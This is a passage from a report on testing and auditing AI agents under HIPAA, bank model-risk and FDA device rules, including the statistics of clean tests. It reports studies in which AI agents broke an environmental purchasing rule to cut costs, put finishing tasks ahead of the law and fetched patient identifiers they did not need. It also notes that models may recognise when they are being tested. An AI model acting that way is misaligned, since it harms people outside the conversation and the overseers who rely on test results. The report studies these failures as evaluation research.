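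Datta and colleagues built a program that works despite such gaps. It marks each term in a log as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and leaves the rest for later evidence or a human auditor. In tests with simulated logs, it could handle the whole Privacy Rule. Tests of AI agents could report results in the same way, since marking every case pass or fail would hide the ones in which nobody knows the purpose.

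HIPAA makes the standard more precise by requiring a hospital, under section 164.514(d), to adopt policies that limit what it sends in routine disclosures and to review unusual ones individually. For insurance claims, the hospital could list the billing codes, dates and charges that an agent may send. A tester could then run 1,000 claims and count how often the agent sent anything else. The OCC's idea of putting limits on an agent's permitted use in writing works similarly. But a perfect score would show only that the agent had followed the hospital's list, and regulators could still decide that the list allowed too much.

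### Tests of legal knowledge

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that current language models can reason about ordinary legal text with some reliability, whereas legal scholars had tended to imagine programmers hard-coding a few fixed constraints. This makes it possible to ask a model directly whether an action is lawful, without first translating the law into code.

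*GoldCoin* (2024), an early example, generated cases from HIPAA's provisions to test whether models reasoned correctly about them. In one case, a doctor sends a patient's blood test results to another doctor to plan treatment. The paper encodes the case's roles, data and purpose much as DeYoung and colleagues did.

*PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) covers HIPAA, the EU's data protection law and its AI Act. It takes its information flows from real court decisions, according to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), so the correct answer comes from a ruling. Models judged compliance more accurately when the researchers supplied the elements of contextual integrity, such as who is sending what to whom, and why. Adding the applicable law improved accuracy further, but irrelevant legal text from a poor search could reduce it. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in establishing those contextual elements, which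 a hospital's agent would have to do for itself.

Financial tests also emphasise knowledge. Part of the benchmark in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) scores an answer out of five for how fully it reproduces the regulatory points in a standard answer. A high score on that part shows that a model can explain a rule, but not that it would obey it. *FinGuard* (2026) instead trains a model to detect breaches of financial regulations in AI conversations, because earlier detectors relied on general categories of harm.

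Other researchers train models to comply. *Context Reasoner*, cited in *ContextLens* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning about privacy and safety rules, rewarding the model for better answers. *Privacy Conductor* accepts that such training reduces inappropriate disclosures, but objects that the model still makes the decision. It argues for limiting what reaches the model.

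### Tests of conduct

Researchers test conduct by giving an agent a job that it could do lawfully or unlawfully. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless-looking requests and compares the agent's tool calls with a marking scheme that cites EU law. It also tests whether putting the law in the agent's instructions helps. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) tested models on 81 requests that would breach medical privacy, 13 of which involved sharing more information than necessary. Telling the models to obey HIPAA reduced the violations but did not eliminate them. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of obeying the law.

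The test closest to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard is *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026). It ran 374,000 trials with five models, nine clinical tasks and 100 synthetic patient records, and checked whether agents called a tool that returns direct identifiers, such as a name, for tasks that didn't require them. An agent could fail even if its final answer included no identifiers.

The researchers made the standard testable by choosing tasks that clearly did not require the identifiers. This is a sensible place to start, since an agent that fails the clear cases will probably fail the doubtful ones too. But passing these tests would not show that an agent can judge whether an old letter about steroids is relevant to an insulin dose.

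*PrivacyPeek* (2026) also measures the information agents acquire, against a minimum scope that reviewers set beforehand for each task. Violations include opening records from the wrong period and gathering evidence that would let the agent infer a sensitive fact. An agent that refuses every task gets a perfect privacy score, so testers need to count unnecessary refusals too, as in the FDA's proposed benchmarks.

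*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model can know a rule without following it. The researchers had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and told them to keep costs down. The assistant's instructions included an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. For printer toner, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and the penalty for breaking it. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

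| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, $2,400 fine but audit unlikely | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

The fine equals the saving and an audit is unlikely, so breaking the rule is cheaper on average. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The researchers describe the effect as substantial in all 12 models, but five stayed at 100% when they added this small fine to a direct command.

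Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, but that range is harder to interpret than the results for direct commands. The neutral wording quoted in the paper says only that a regulation covers such purchases, so a model had to guess what the regulation required. Another version said that certification was not mandatory, so choosing an uncertified supplier was hardly a violation. Most of the models were also open-weight ones that companies can run themselves, and stronger models may behave differently.

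In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so a test of legal knowledge would not have caught these failures. A manager's request to save money could also lead an agent to abandon the rule. For a requirement this simple, the company would do better to remove uncertified suppliers from the list the agent can order from.

Finance researchers are building similar tests. *ReguSim* (2026) turns financial rules into constraints that a program can check, in a simulation where the rules are fixed and prices are set externally. It also examines whether one agent's explanation of its conduct changes another model's judgement of whether the agent broke a rule.

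### Duties that apply to the whole bank

An agent that passes every test of its own conduct may still contribute to a breach, because some duties concern an institution's overall results. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a 2026 paper by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of Santander bank's AI lab, shows how this could happen in lending.

Suppose two customers are equally creditworthy, with a true score of 700, but the bank has less information about the second. A cautious program subtracts twice its uncertainty from each score. If the uncertainty is 10 points for the first customer and 25 for the second, their adjusted scores are 680 and 650. With a cut-off of 660, the bank approves only the first.

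The program would always pass a test that checks whether customers with the same adjusted score get the same decision. But if short credit histories are more common in one ethnic group, the bank will approve fewer people from that group even when they are just as likely to repay. According to de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, legal risk under fair-lending law can depend on this overall pattern. Their evidence is a mathematical counterexample and simulations, which show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. For the payment-plan agent, the bank would need to compare offers across many customers as well as check individual conversations.

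### How AI companies write their own rules

AI companies also write behavioural requirements for their models. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a "constitution" for its Claude models, and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. These documents cover far more situations than HIPAA does, but writing them raises some of the same problems, including how to establish a purpose, when to allow exceptions and what to do when duties conflict.

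HIPAA lists permitted purposes, but a general-purpose model usually has to infer a purpose from the conversation and the instructions of the business using it. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to follow a business's unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it and little potential for harm. That is reasonable for a shop's customer service assistant, but a hospital needs an actual permitted purpose, however plausible its instruction sounds.

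HIPAA's exceptions are mostly written into its clauses. The Model Spec has some rules that nobody using the model can change, and defaults that businesses or users can. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies heavily on Claude's judgement. Judgement helps in situations the drafters did not foresee, but it is hard to test in the same way as a legal standard, because testers have to decide what good judgement would have been.

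Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, say that Anthropic's original constitution contained competing values but gave little guidance on choosing between them, a problem the 2026 version tries to correct. OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks instructions by their source. Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct puts human control ahead of completing a task and would have a model fail rather than get around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

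Ranking instructions by source resolves only some conflicts. Suppose a hospital tells its agent to send insurers only billing fields, and a doctor asks it to send the whole chart. The chain of command favours the hospital. But if the hospital asks the agent to send the whole chart, the ranking doesn't help. The agent has to rely on the Model Spec's general instruction to comply with the law, so it still has to decide how much information is necessary.

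Kolt and colleagues argue that law has better tools for such questions because courts have long applied general principles to real disputes and given reasons. They note that the Model Spec explains a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. They also value the public's role in making law, which company documents largely lack. These are good reasons to copy the law's methods, such as publishing decided cases with reasons. They are weaker evidence that the law already has the answers, since HHS has published very little on how the minimum necessary standard applies to AI agents.

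### Is obeying the law enough?

HIPAA doesn't require an agent's advice to be correct, so legal compliance may seem a poor substitute for good conduct. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier online post by Cullen O'Keefe, made a more general version of this objection. The commenter argued that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is a good idea in all circumstances, so developers should concentrate on encoding what people want.

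O'Keefe replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it in pursuit of their goals. The proposal also covered only a defined set of laws. The purchasing experiment supports O'Keefe's side, because those agents broke an environmental regulation by following the company's preference for saving money. The regulation protected people outside the conversation, as privacy and lending laws often do.

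In their later article, O'Keefe and colleagues say that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They focus on high-stakes settings such as government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines this idea on legal and technical grounds. The question remains open among specialists. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty scholars but does not claim a consensus.

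Kolt and colleagues accept part of the objection. They call legal compliance a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, because the law does not address many important choices. They also warn that obeying the law perfectly can be harmful, as when a self-driving car stays within the speed limit during a medical emergency. An agent might also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose.

Hospitals and banks have a more practical reason to care whether an AI system follows the law, since they are responsible for breaches even if the law doesn't cover everything that matters. But they should be careful about relying on a benchmark to show that a system complies. Kolt and colleagues warn that training models to score well on legal tests may inadvertently produce models that break the law in ways the tests don't detect. They recommend adding expert review and deliberately trying to make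 the system fail in situations the benchmark leaves out.

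## How much do audits and validation tests reveal?

Hospitals and banks that can't rely on a benchmark alone usually turn to audits, which can examine paperwork, controls or behaviour. To check the policy that limits a hospital's billing agent to codes, dates and charges, a paperwork auditor reads the policy and confirms that somebody approved it. A controls auditor tests the safeguards meant to enforce it, for instance by signing in as the agent and trying to open a psychiatric consultation. A behaviour auditor reads a sample of the claims the agent has sent.

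An auditor can check the policy, the access limits or the agent's behaviour, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. The policy may be sound while the agent still has the wide access that a technician gave it during a trial. Even if the access limits work, the agent may copy a remark about the patient's drinking from a permitted field into the claim's comments box. Checking behaviour could catch both faults, but only in the claims the auditor reads, and only if the auditor knows what a correct claim looks like.

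| Regime | What the regulator mostly examines | Who tests behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Paperwork, such as policies, notices and risk analyses | Often nobody, until a complaint or a breach |
| Bank guidance on model risk | The bank's validation reports and its controls over models | The bank's own reviewers, who compare estimates with outcomes |
| Medical device law | The manufacturer's test results and documentation | The manufacturer before sale; afterwards doctors and patients, if they report problems |

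### HIPAA's desk audits

Congress ordered HHS in 2009 to audit organisations periodically for compliance with HIPAA. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), the department's Office for Civil Rights audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017, then stopped. It had also planned some comprehensive visits but carried out only "desk audits", in which organisations send in their policies and other documents.

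The office's published audit protocol contains 180 requirements. The desk audits covered at most eight of them, and no single audit covered all eight. Three concerned privacy notices and patients' access to their records, three concerned notification after a breach, and two concerned the Security Rule's duties to analyse and manage risk. None concerned physical or technical safeguards, such as access controls and activity logs. An auditor could therefore confirm that a hospital had documented the risk of intruders without learning whether its systems would keep intruders out.

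Even so, the audits showed that many organisations had made negligible efforts to comply, and the office identified serious problems at more than 70 of the 207. It opened further reviews of three. It did not require the others to correct anything or confirm that they had, and it did not track whether the programme improved security.

The Office for Civil Rights accepted three of the inspector general's four recommendations but rejected the one on ensuring that organisations fix the faults an audit finds. It replied that the audits were voluntary and meant as technical assistance, that compulsory corrections might discourage organisations from taking part, and that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan. The inspector general answered that an organisation that pays must still comply. The inspector general has the better argument on that point. The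 office's worry about participation is reasonable for a free advice programme, but patients learn little from one about whether their hospital is now safe.

Sources conflict on when the audits resumed. The HHS Office for Civil Rights announced on its web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, last reviewed on December 31, 2024, that it had started auditing 50 organisations on the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. A senior official gave the starting date as December 2024, according to The HIPAA Journal's *OCR's Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway*. But the office's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024 states that it initiated no audits that year, for lack of money. Perhaps the office announced the round in December and began the work later.

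By July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General had closed three recommendations as implemented, including the one to extend audits to physical and technical safeguards. It closed the disputed recommendation, on correcting faults, as unimplemented. The audits should therefore now check some of these safeguards, but they cover only 50 organisations, a tiny share of the country's hospitals, clinics and insurers.

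This would improve audits of AI agents. An auditor of technical safeguards could ask whether the agent has its own login and whether the hospital examines its logs. But the auditor would still have to read some of last month's insurance claims to learn what the agent had put in them.

### What JPMorgan's reviewers approved

Bank validation is supposed to examine more than paperwork. Its best-documented failure came less than a year after the agencies issued SR 11-7. In the 2012 "London Whale" case, named for the size of one trader's positions, JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default.

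The office measured its risk with a *value-at-risk* (VaR) model, which estimates a loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. In January 2012 the office's VaR went over its limit when a new model was already in preparation. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update*, a presentation on the bank's own investigation, records that senior managers temporarily raised the limit for the whole firm "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model. The bank's independent Model Review Group approved that model in late January.

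The reviewers had seen that staff calculated the figure on spreadsheets, one of the model's main weaknesses. According to the finance magazine CFO, the reviewers called this process "error prone". They approved the model anyway, and the bank never completed the upgrade that would have automated the calculation.

They also left out some fairly easy checks. According to Henrico Dolfing (2024), a consultant, the group did only limited back-testing (comparing the model's past estimates with actual gains and losses) and did not compare the new model's results with those of the existing model. The developer had never built a value-at-risk model before and had too little support.

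The reviewers missed a formula error that lowered the reported risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The spreadsheet was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead, as the website Forensic Legibility explains. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended calculation gives 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%, while the spreadsheet gives 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the error halved every measured movement and made the market look much calmer than it was.

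A comparison with the old model would have given the reviewers a reason to look for such a mistake. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investor site's summary of the Senate's investigation, reports that the new model halved the office's measured risk overnight. The portfolio had not shrunk by half. When the bank later returned to the old model, it put the office's average value at risk for the first quarter at $129 million, almost twice the new model's figure.

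SR 11-7 calls for effective challenge, and JPMorgan's organisation chart appeared to provide this because the reviewers worked outside the trading office. But their managers had already planned around a lower risk figure, so a fall in measured risk that would normally have looked suspicious was what everybody had been waiting for. CFO also reports that some risk managers inside the trading office did not feel independent enough to question its practices.

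A correct model might not have prevented the loss. Insider Monkey reports that by mid-April the office had exceeded another of its risk limits by 1,074% and had been over it for 71 days, and that someone at the bank had dismissed as "garbage" a different measure that indicated a possible $6.3 billion loss. People who ignored those signals might have ignored a higher value-at-risk figure too. The case is public only because it went so badly, and nobody outside the banks and their regulators can count the faulty models that reviewers stopped.

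### When a low estimate saves the bank money

A better test of validation would compare many banks' estimates with what later happened. New capital rules introduced in Germany in 2007 made such a test possible. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. The new rules, which followed the international Basel II agreement, allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital.

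*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose this option, using data on loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital, and they approved models one loan portfolio at a time. So for several years, the same bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others.

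| | Loans where the estimate set capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

On average, the banks gave lower risk estimates to the loans that defaulted more often. They also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

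The averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues also compared banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. For example, a furniture maker might borrow from two banks, one that holds the loan in a portfolio with an approved model and one whose portfolio is still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate sets its capital requirement. Estimates that set capital were 22 to 29% lower. If the bank waiting for approval put the furniture maker's risk at 1%, the bank with the approved model would typically have put it between 0.71% and 0.78%.

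The gap was wider where banks had more to gain, such as at those with little spare capital. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the rules had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates.

To get one of these models approved, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to validate the model every year. The approved models ranked borrowers by default risk better than the others did. But a model can rank borrowers perfectly and still put every borrower's risk at half its true level, so a test of ranking would not have revealed the problem.

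Behn and colleagues favour the explanation that banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and that the models became less reliable once capital depended on them. They accept that other explanations are possible, and they do not allege fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have systematically lowered their existing estimates. The underestimates were worst for loans made after the reform. The German banks were also under different rules from SR 11-7, which does not itself reward low estimates. But a similar incentive exists in AI, where the company that sells an agent often tests it and profits if the tests go well.

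By contrast, more recent European figures show that banks overestimated default risk on average. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) used reports that banks across the European Union filed between 2017 and 2024. Estimated default probabilities averaged about 1.5 times the actual default rates, probably partly because of better data and larger safety margins in the models. But banks varied widely, and one bank's caution does not cover another's losses. At the tenth of banks with the lowest ratios of estimated to actual defaults, estimates were about half the actual rate or less.

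The same study shows how much an audit's result can depend on the statistical test used. Casellina and colleagues tested banks' estimates of default risk for loans to small and medium-sized companies. A standard test that treats every default as independent found the estimates too low for 16.7% of this lending. The share fell to around 3% when the researchers allowed for companies' tendency to default together and for bad years' tendency to follow bad years. A supervisor using the simpler test would have ordered many banks to repair models whose estimates looked too low only because of a recession.

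### Recalls and missing reports

Medical device manufacturers have to give the FDA evidence about the product itself, so device law comes closest to an outside check of behaviour before sale. The strength of that evidence varies a good deal. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorisations of AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 devices had evidence from a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen unpublished tests, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one of the 226 devices could not have read them.

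*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved devices with no reported clinical validation.

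This suggests that more testing before sale would have found some of the faults. We can't tell how many, because devices with and without clinical validation differ in other ways. Publicly traded companies accounted for about half of the devices but more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of reliability. A recall may mean only a software update, and a device that hasn't been recalled may be reliable or may be unused.

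Reports of harm are an even weaker source. The FDA collects them from manufacturers, hospitals and patients and publishes them in a database. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 cases and that another 148 reports contained too little information to tell. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports they studied. They also argue that the reporting form is better suited to broken equipment than to a model used on patients unlike those in its training data.

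A Reuters investigation from February 2026, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, found that the FDA had received a few reports of malfunctions in a navigation system for sinus surgery before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries afterwards. The reports are unconfirmed, and the company says no credible evidence links the AI to injuries. Nobody can tell whether the failure rate rose, let alone whether AI was responsible, without knowing how many operations used each version.

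Most of these studies concern predictive tools. If a predictive tool misses a tumour, a later scan or biopsy may expose the mistake. But if a generative assistant summarises a long chart and leaves out an old steroid prescription, the doctor could read a fluent summary and choose a slightly wrong dose. The doctor may never discover why the patient's blood sugar stayed high, in which case nobody would report the error.

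### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the hospital avoids these weaknesses and tests its insulin agent directly in 3,000 realistic conversations, and the agent makes no dangerous mistakes. The agent could still make many such mistakes later.

If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, testers usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

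(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical *rule of three*, if an agent passes all 3,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. An agent that failed that often would produce about 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

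| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. The test result doesn't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails once in 5,000 conversations. If there is one failure in 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

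Whether 1,000 failures in a million is acceptable depends on the failure. If the bank's agent wrongly waives a small fee 1,000 times, the bank can absorb the cost. If the hospital's agent recommends ten times the correct insulin dose 1,000 times, patients could die, unless a doctor or a fixed limit in the software catches the error. Sampling ordinary conversations can't establish safety against failures like these on its own, because nobody could run enough of them. This is a strong argument for controls that make the worst actions impossible.

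### When 3/n is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, that the agent stays the same afterwards, and that whoever marks the answers notices every failure. In practice, all four assumptions may be false, and the errors usually make the agent look safer than it is.

Marking errors are the simplest to correct for. If the markers notice only half of the dangerous answers, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, so the rate could be as high as 2,000 in a million even if the markers find no failures in 3,000 tests. A language model that marks the answers might share the agent's blind spots, and could then miss nearly all the failures of one kind.

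Test cases are often not independent, because realistic ones take a lot of work to write. A team might produce 3,000 conversations by rewording 100 basic cases 30 times each. If the agent handles every version of a case in the same way, the team has run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%, not 0.1%. Rewording is still useful for checking whether the agent's answers are stable. When no failures appear, wrongly assuming independence makes the agent look better tested than it is. In the European bank study, the same assumption made sound models look faulty, because failures had occurred in clusters.

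Unrepresentative test cases can cause larger errors. Suppose an agent passes all 3,000 test conversations, which all involve alert patients who type clearly, but in 1% of real conversations the patient is confused because of low blood sugar. If the agent gives dangerous advice in a fifth of those conversations, it will fail 2,000 times in a million, twice the upper limit calculated from the test. Passing 3 million tests with alert patients would lower the calculated limit to one failure in a million, but the agent would still fail 2,000 times in a million real conversations.

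*Contamination* causes a similar error. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the data a model learned from, because the model may repeat an answer it couldn't have worked out. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new problems to match a popular public benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little difference. If the model had already seen 2,700 of the hospital's 3,000 cases in published collections, only the other 300 would be safe to count, and the limit would be 1 in 100.

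Published test cases let manufacturers compare products, but they soon end up in training data. Writing new cases and keeping them secret avoids this problem but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the cases are any good. The same trade-off would apply to the FDA's proposed benchmarks.

AI models may also recognise that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026. Validation in the three sectors was not designed for products that might behave differently as a result.

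Testers can learn more from a limited number of cases by concentrating on the dangerous ones. If confused patients are in 1% of conversations, a million conversations include about 10,000 with such patients. If the hospital uses all 3,000 tests on this group and sees no failure, the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 applies to those 10,000 conversations, so they could include up to about 10 failures instead of thousands. This works only if the hospital knows roughly how common such patients are, can imitate them realistically, and tests everybody else separately.

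Deliberate attempts to break the agent, often called *red teaming*, can show that a failure exists, such as recommending a fatal dose. Attackers might find it in 20 attempts when 3,000 ordinary conversations would have missed it. But they choose cases they expect to cause trouble, so one success in 20 does not mean that the agent fails in 5% of ordinary use. If they find nothing, the formula doesn't apply, because their cases were not sampled from real conversations.

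Logs of real use avoid the problem of unrepresentative cases. If clinicians review a random 3,000 of the agent's conversations with patients and find no dangerous advice, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous advice is again 1 in 1,000, but the sample includes confused patients in roughly their true proportion. However, the hospital has to let the agent talk to patients before it can collect this evidence.

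## What happens when the AI model changes after it has been checked?

A hospital that reviews 3,000 of its agent's conversations learns about the version of the agent that took part in them. If the supplier replaces the foundation model the following week, the calculated limit of 1 failure in 1,000 no longer applies to the software in use. The new model may be better on average and still make a mistake with insulin that the old one never made.

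Other parts of an AI product can change besides the foundation model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's August discussion paper, lists the product's prompts (its standing instructions to the model), its method of looking up documents, its safety filters and its user interface. The product's maker controls most of these. A supplier's update to the foundation model is harder to manage, because the maker may not choose its timing or even hear about it. Suppliers also retire old models, so tying a product to one version only delays the change.

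### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lists future changes and the tests for each. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

The FDA described the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Most AI devices still have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among the 168 such devices authorised in 2024, or one in six, and more than half were in radiology.

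FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and FDA's 2025 reissue of that guidance keeps the same three parts:

- *Description of modifications*: each planned change, the reason for it, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether it will reach every device or only those at certain sites.
- *Modification protocol*: how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker sets the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data apart from the training data.
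- *Impact assessment*: the benefits and risks of each change, first separately and then in combination with the others.

A maker must not release a version that fails its tests, unless the maker traces the failure to something outside the plan and the version then passes. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can ask a court to stop its sale.

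The guidance also tells makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a plan allows a loss of 3 percentage points in accuracy, and three updates in a row each lose 2 points. Each update would pass a comparison with the version before it, but the third would be 6 points less accurate than the device the FDA authorised.

### One update that passes and one that needs a new submission

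Suppose an insulin app for adults takes patients' spoken glucose readings and passes them to a fixed dosing rule, as UpDoc's product does. In tests, the original version recognises 1,940 of 2,000 readings correctly, or 97%. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the speech software on more accents if accuracy falls by no more than 1 percentage point, a limit called the *non-inferiority margin*. The retrained version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −1 percentage point.

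The retrained version correctly hears 27 readings that the original got wrong, and mishears 23 that the original got right. That is a net gain of 4 readings, or 0.2 points. The two versions differ on 50 readings, so the uncertainty is roughly:

1.96 × √50 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 points

The interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to +0.9. The update passes, and the maker can release it without asking the FDA again, though it should revise the labelling and tell users. If the maker had found the same proportions in a test of only 200 readings, the interval would have been about −2.0 to +2.4 and the update would have failed. The maker therefore also needs to run a large enough test to meet the pass mark.

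If the retrained software turns out to understand children well, the maker needs a new submission to sell the app for them, because the authorised device and its plan cover only adults. Other improvements can also require a new submission. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains a hospital monitor that detects when patients become unstable, and finds that it can now predict instability. The company can't advertise this under its plan, which contains no test of prediction. A maker also needs a new submission if it makes a listed change but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one it agreed with the FDA.

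Much depends on the margin, as an update to Fibresolve shows. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its second version, made under a change plan, also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 300 patients. The share of fibrosis cases detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. The confidence interval for the difference was −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points. The update passed because the lower end of that interval was well above the plan's margin of −10 points.

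That margin is generous for a product that finds 41% of cases, since a 10-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The study, by the product's maker, also reused the patients from the company's test of the first version. This makes the comparison fair to both versions, but a company that keeps returning to the same patients learns which ones its software gets wrong, so the test becomes less independent each time.

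### Updates that nobody can describe in advance

A change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A supplier's next foundation model is hard to include because the modification protocol is supposed to explain how the maker will retrain the model and on what data, and a company that uses a supplier's model knows neither. The company could list "replace the supplier's model" as one planned change and promise to repeat every test on the finished product, but the FDA would then be approving a switch to a model that neither it nor the company had seen.

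European lawmakers face the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification unless the provider defined the modification in advance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. The European Commission has proposed adding change plans to the EU's medical device law, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply.

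In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate a supplier's updates. It is considering controls that range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One option is *re-benchmarking*, in which the maker repeats the tests it ran before sale and compares the scores.

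Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, suggested in 2024 that device makers rerun a test every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. This would work for large changes. If an update raises the rate of dangerous answers to 1 in 100, a nightly run of 300 representative cases has about a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. If the rate rises to only 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 26%, and repeating the same 300 cases the next night adds little.

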